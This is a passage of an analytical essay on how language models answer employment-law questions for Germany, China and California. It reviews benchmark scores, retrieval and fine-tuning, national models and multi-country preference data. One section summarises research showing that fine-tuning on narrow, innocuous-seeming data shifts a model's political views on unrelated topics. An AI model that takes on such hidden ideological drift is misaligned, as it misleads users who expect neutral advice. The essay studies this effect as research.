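- The single-country task names one country and asks for the right conclusion under its law.
- In the combination task, every option gives a conclusion for each of the three countries, and the model has to pick the option that is right for all of them.
- The matching task offers a pool of conclusions, and the model has to assign the right one to each country.

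The table shows the percentage of correct answers for six of the 17 models.

| Model | Single country, Germany | Combination | Matching, all three right | Matching, Germany right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 50.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.4 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 45.3 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 93.5 | 99.6 | 71.8 | 94.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 66.0 |
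| Qwen3-8B | 57.1 | 89.2 | 12.1 | 34.3 |

When the prompt named the country, the leading models answered German questions almost perfectly. Their scores are consistent with GPT-5.6 missing one of 77 German questions and Claude Opus 4.8 missing two. Some smaller models knew much less German law than Chinese or Californian law, a gap that adding "in Germany" to a prompt can't fix. Qwen3-8B got 95 percent of the Chinese questions and 90 percent of the Californian ones right, but only 57 percent of the German ones.

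The near-perfect scores probably overstate the leading models' knowledge. Before lawyers reviewed a question, the researchers gave it to GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and kept it only if all three agreed and cited acceptable sources. This filter removes questions that are difficult for leading models, including those on which German lawyers might disagree, and a manager's real question about a dismissal may be one of them.

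The combination task is also easier than it looks. If Qwen3-8B had to work out each country's rule separately, its single-country scores imply that it would get all three right about 49 percent of the time (0.948 × 0.896 × 0.571), but it scored 89 percent. A model can reject an option because of one wrong conclusion, so accuracy on Chinese law may be enough for it to find the right combination even if it can't apply the German rule.

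### What the matching scores measure

The researchers infer from the matching task that models can find plausible conclusions but fail to connect each one with the right country. This would be a serious weakness in an HR assistant for a company with staff in Munich and Vienna. However, the error patterns of GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro suggest another explanation.

GPT-5.6 matched China correctly in 47.6 percent of items, California in 46.6 percent and Germany in 50.7 percent. It got all three right in 43.7 percent of items, compared with the roughly 11 percent expected if its errors had been independent. In the items it failed, it usually matched no country. Confusion between two countries can't explain most of these failures, because swapping the Chinese and German conclusions, for example, would still leave the Californian one right. When Claude Opus 4.8 failed an item, it still matched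 one or two of the three countries on average, as one would expect from ordinary legal mistakes.

GPT-5.6 also did worse than the much older Llama 3.3 at matching Germany, though it did slightly better on German law in the single-country task. The low scores are even stranger because GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had to agree on every matching item before it entered the benchmark, yet their successors got fewer than half of the items right. Most likely, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro misread the required answer format, or the scoring program misread their replies. Reading a sample of the failed replies would settle the question. Until then, Claude's 86.9 percent is a better guide to what a leading model can do.

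### Retrieval and fine-tuning for legal sources

Models were much worse at citing the law than at choosing the right conclusion. On the single-country task in *CrossLex*, GPT-5.6 chose the right conclusion 99.6 percent of the time, but its citation score was only 60.0 out of 100. This score is F1, which combines the share of cited sources that are correct with the share of required sources that the model cites. If an answer needs one statute and a model cites it along with an irrelevant one, the shares are 0.5 and 1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 = 0.67, or 67 out of 100. A second measure, Grounded Joint, counts the citation score only when the answer is right.

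The researchers tried retrieval and fine-tuning. For retrieval, a keyword search found relevant legal texts from the right country and added them to the prompt. This improved the choice of answer in some settings but barely improved Grounded Joint. They also fine-tuned small models on the benchmark's training questions using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. Fine-tuning substantially improved citations and Grounded Joint, and some of the small models came close to or surpassed much larger commercial ones. The paper charts the results without exact figures, so the size of the gain is hard to state.

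It is also unclear whether the small models learned anything general. The researchers put all questions about one set of facts in either the training data or the test data, which prevents the crudest form of leakage. But they didn't keep sets of facts about the same legal issue together. About 70 percent of the sets went into training and 20 percent into the test. If the split was random, the chance that none of the other six sets on a test set's issue were in training was 0.3⁶, or less than one in a thousand. The same 55 issues therefore almost certainly appear in both the training and test data.

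Most sets of facts lead to the usual legal result for their issue, so a fine-tuned model could memorise which statute goes with which issue. This would still help a company whose managers keep asking the same questions, but it wouldn't help much with new ones. A stricter test would leave some issues, such as dismissal, out of training entirely and then ask the model about them.

### How narrow training data can spread an ideology

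Fine-tuning can shift a model's views on subjects that the training data never mention. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of questions and answers that a company could plausibly use. One pair of datasets contained the same 200 economics questions, with market-friendly answers in one and market-sceptical answers in the other. The answers were written in dry academic prose and mentioned no parties or politicians. All the datasets passed OpenAI's moderation check.

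The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about ten other areas, including criminal justice, the environment and education. Another copy of GPT-4.1 rated each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The table shows how far the average rating moved from the original model's.

| Training data | Examples | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| Market-friendly economics | 200 | −0.19 |
| Market-sceptical economics | 200 | +0.17 |
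| Market-oriented business advice | 62 | −0.14 |
| Progressive business advice | 62 | +0.13 |
| HR advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | +0.15 |
| Published texts from right-leaning American think tanks | 147 | −0.07 |
| Published texts from left-leaning American think tanks | 92 | +0.11 |

The HR dataset most closely resembles the work of an employment assistant. One answer advises caution about requiring everyone to return to the office, because such rules burden carers and disabled employees. Fine-tuning on 50 such answers moved the model almost as far left as 200 answers on market-sceptical economics. The fine-tuned model also endorsed disruptive "direct action" against fascists, a subject far from HR policy.

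Fine-tuning also changed which German party the model agreed with most on the 2021 version of the Wahl-O-Mat. For the original GPT-4.1, it was the Greens, at 86 percent. After training on the market-friendly economics answers, rewritten in an ordinary chatbot tone, it was the free-market FDP, at 77 percent. For a model trained on 100 answers that favoured country music and similar tastes, it was the far-right AfD, at 89 percent.

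Graham and colleagues call this ideological generalisation and suggest that the model infers what sort of person would write the answers, then plays that person in other contexts. However, models they trained on balanced economics answers as a control also moved to the right, which weakens part of their case. On a test of extreme right-wing statements, the score rose from 0.09 to 0.28 after training on either market-friendly or balanced answers. When they repeated the experiment on Gemma 3, a smaller open model, balanced answers moved it further right (−0.060) than market-friendly ones did (−0.039).

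Some of the rightward movement therefore probably comes from the academic style, or from fine-tuning itself, rather than from market-friendly content. The leftward shifts are harder to explain this way. The evidence of a rightward effect is also better on a test built from American opinion polls, where the market-friendly data moved GPT-4.1 three times as far as the balanced data did.

The researchers also compared fine-tuning with a system prompt that contained five of the training examples and told the model to keep the same perspective on all topics. On economics, the market-friendly prompt moved the model nearly as far as fine-tuning did (−0.21 against −0.26). On the ten other subjects, the same prompt had almost no effect on average, while fine-tuning moved the model by about 0.2. The market-sceptical prompt, however, shifted the model by about 0.15 on other subjects. The comparison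 slightly favours prompts because five examples carry less information than 200.

Mixing the economics data with an equal number of ordinary requests, such as programming questions, removed most of the rightward shift but only about half of the leftward one. Accuracy on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original for every GPT-4.1 model except one trained on false health claims. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned assistant still worked would probably not notice the shift.

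### Tuning a model on German labour law

A company fine-tuning a model on German dismissals could get 200 accurate answers from either a union's legal guide or an employers' law firm. The union's answers would concentrate on how employees can contest a dismissal, and the law firm's on how employers can ensure that a dismissal survives a court challenge. Graham and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of source could influence what the model later recommends about taxes or immigration.

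A model trained mostly on American arguments about labour law may associate strong protection against dismissal with the political left. If it is then fine-tuned on 200 explanations of German law, it may infer that their author is left-wing, even if the explanations are neutral. That inference would be unfounded, because every employment lawyer in Germany has to explain the same statute. Nobody appears to have tested whether models make this inference.

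A direct test would train one copy of a model on 200 answers about German employment law, a second on 200 about American employment law in the same style, and a third on 200 about recipes and spreadsheets. If the first copy moved left relative to the other two, the content of German law would be the likely cause. In some test questions, the liberal option should again be the more left-wing one, to distinguish a move to the left from a new preference for coordinated institutions.

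A more ordinary danger is that the model replaces its American default with a new one. After training on 200 questions that all concern Munich, it may wrongly give German notice periods to an employee in Vienna or Ohio. The training data should therefore include the same facts under several countries' laws, as *CrossLex* does, along with examples in which the model asks where the employee works.

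### Models built for one country

If a default comes from training, a country could try to avoid it by building its own model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, recommends that a model contain the country's statutes, case-law standards and administrative rules, either in its parameters or in a retrieval system.

The results so far are modest. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested national models on questions from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. GPT-4o beat the French company Mistral's model on the French questions (98 to 95 percent), a leading Korean model on the Korean ones (88 to 72) and a Thai model on the Thai ones (73 to 46). A Nordic model from AI Sweden did far worse than GPT-4o on the Norwegian questions. Only China's Qwen2-72B beat GPT-4o on questions about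 its own country, by 85 percent to 82.

All of these models are now old. The Thai and Nordic ones were small versions of Meta's Llama 3 with further training, so their size may explain much of the gap. The exams also measure knowledge of a particular country, whereas a default appears only when the user doesn't name a country.

Wang and Suresh's audit covers that case, though only for American and Chinese developers. In English, two of the three Chinese models used Chinese rules in 3 percent and 7 percent of their answers, averaged over the three system prompts, and the third, Qwen3-8B, never did. Wang and Suresh note that Chinese developers train on large amounts of English text as well as Chinese. A model built in Tokyo or Berlin and trained on the same English web pages may well give American answers to English questions too.

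Tests of values show a similar pattern. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* compared ten Chinese and ten American models with survey respondents from both countries, and all twenty models answered more like the Americans. On questions about ethical values, a model was 0.008 closer to people from its developer's country, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. Writing the prompt in those people's language brought it 0.042 closer, about five times as much. Luther and Brown likewise found that none of the eight models they tested matched Chinese survey answers well, even though two came from China.

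No published experiment appears to have asked a German, Nordic or Japanese national model an employment question without naming a country. A national developer could influence the answer by choosing the example conversations for post-training. A model's good German grammar and high scores on German exams don't show that its developer has done so.

### Preference data from several countries

Developers could also keep their models and change who rates the answers. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) made the most ambitious attempt in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between chatbot answers that reflected different values, such as a religious and a secular reply to someone who is grieving. People within each country disagreed a great deal, but the 21 models in the study hardly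 differed, and the range of their English answers covered only 41 percent of people's preferences.

This uniformity limits what a model can learn from any rater. Zhang and colleagues drew sets of four answers from the same model, and on average only 15 percent of the sets contained an answer that reflected traditional values. A religious rater who sees four secular answers can only pick the best secular one. Four tuning methods struggled to learn the missing preferences from such data, even when the answers came from 21 different models. The formula for preference tuning implies the same limit, because it reweights the answers a model already gives and can't raise the probability of one it never gives.

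To fix this, the researchers asked one model for four responses "that represent diverse values". The share of response sets with a traditional answer rose to 60 percent, and all four tuning methods then learned the different preferences much better. They used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from the five countries, none of which Hall and Soskice class as coordinated.

The same method could work for employment law. If all four answers about a dismissal apply American rules, a rater in Munich can't express a preference for German ones. A developer could instead prompt the model for one answer under American law, one under German law, one that compares the two and one that asks where the user works.

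In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) included raters from a coordinated economy. They had 1,095 people, about half in Germany and half in the United States, rate answers to gender-related prompts. They report significant differences by gender, age, politics and ethnicity, but none by country, which their analysis also included. The prompts didn't concern national rules, so the result isn't evidence that German and American raters would agree about dismissal law.

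How developers combine the ratings also matters. Ali and colleagues found that training on every individual rating reduced a model's toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.158 for training on the majority's verdict. If nine Americans and one German rate an answer that presents at-will employment as the general rule, the answer will be labeled accurate by majority vote, and the German's objection will disappear from the data.

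### Choosing between fine-tuning and a prompt

The table compares the two remedies for a company that wants an assistant to give correct German answers.

| | System prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed | A few sentences and some test questions | Dozens or hundreds of checked examples, a training run and tests for side effects |
| Missing legal knowledge | Can supply it only as text in the prompt | Can add it, most reliably for issues in the training data |
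| When the law changes | Edit the prompt or the retrieved statutes | Write new examples and train again |
| Effect on other subjects | Ends when the developer removes the prompt | Remains in that version of the model |

Checking the examples probably costs more than the training. If a lawyer spends ten minutes on each of 200 answers and charges 200 euros an hour, the bill is about 6,700 euros. Ratings from ordinary people are much cheaper. Ali and colleagues paid their participants about $6,000 for 27,375 ratings, or 22 cents each. But most people can't judge whether an answer states a German notice period correctly.

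The German cabinet's current plans to change the rules on dismissal and fixed-term contracts show a drawback of storing legal rules in a model's parameters. If parliament passes them, a company with a retrieval system can replace the old statutes in its database on the day the new ones take effect. A company that relies on a fine-tuned model would have to train the old rule out of it, and until then the model's answers could still confidently present that rule as current law.

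For most companies using a leading model, a better first step is therefore to name the country in the prompt and retrieve the statutes for deadlines and amounts. Fine-tuning is most justified for a small model that a company runs on its own computers, perhaps because its personnel files must stay on site. Such a model may not know enough German law for a prompt to work.

Neither remedy reaches people who use a general chatbot on their own unless its developer applies it. Developers may do best to train the model to ask which country a question concerns. Training conversations in which a model asks where an employee works don't go out of date when a parliament changes the notice period. They also express no opinion about how strongly the law should protect that employee, so the model has less ideology to pick up.
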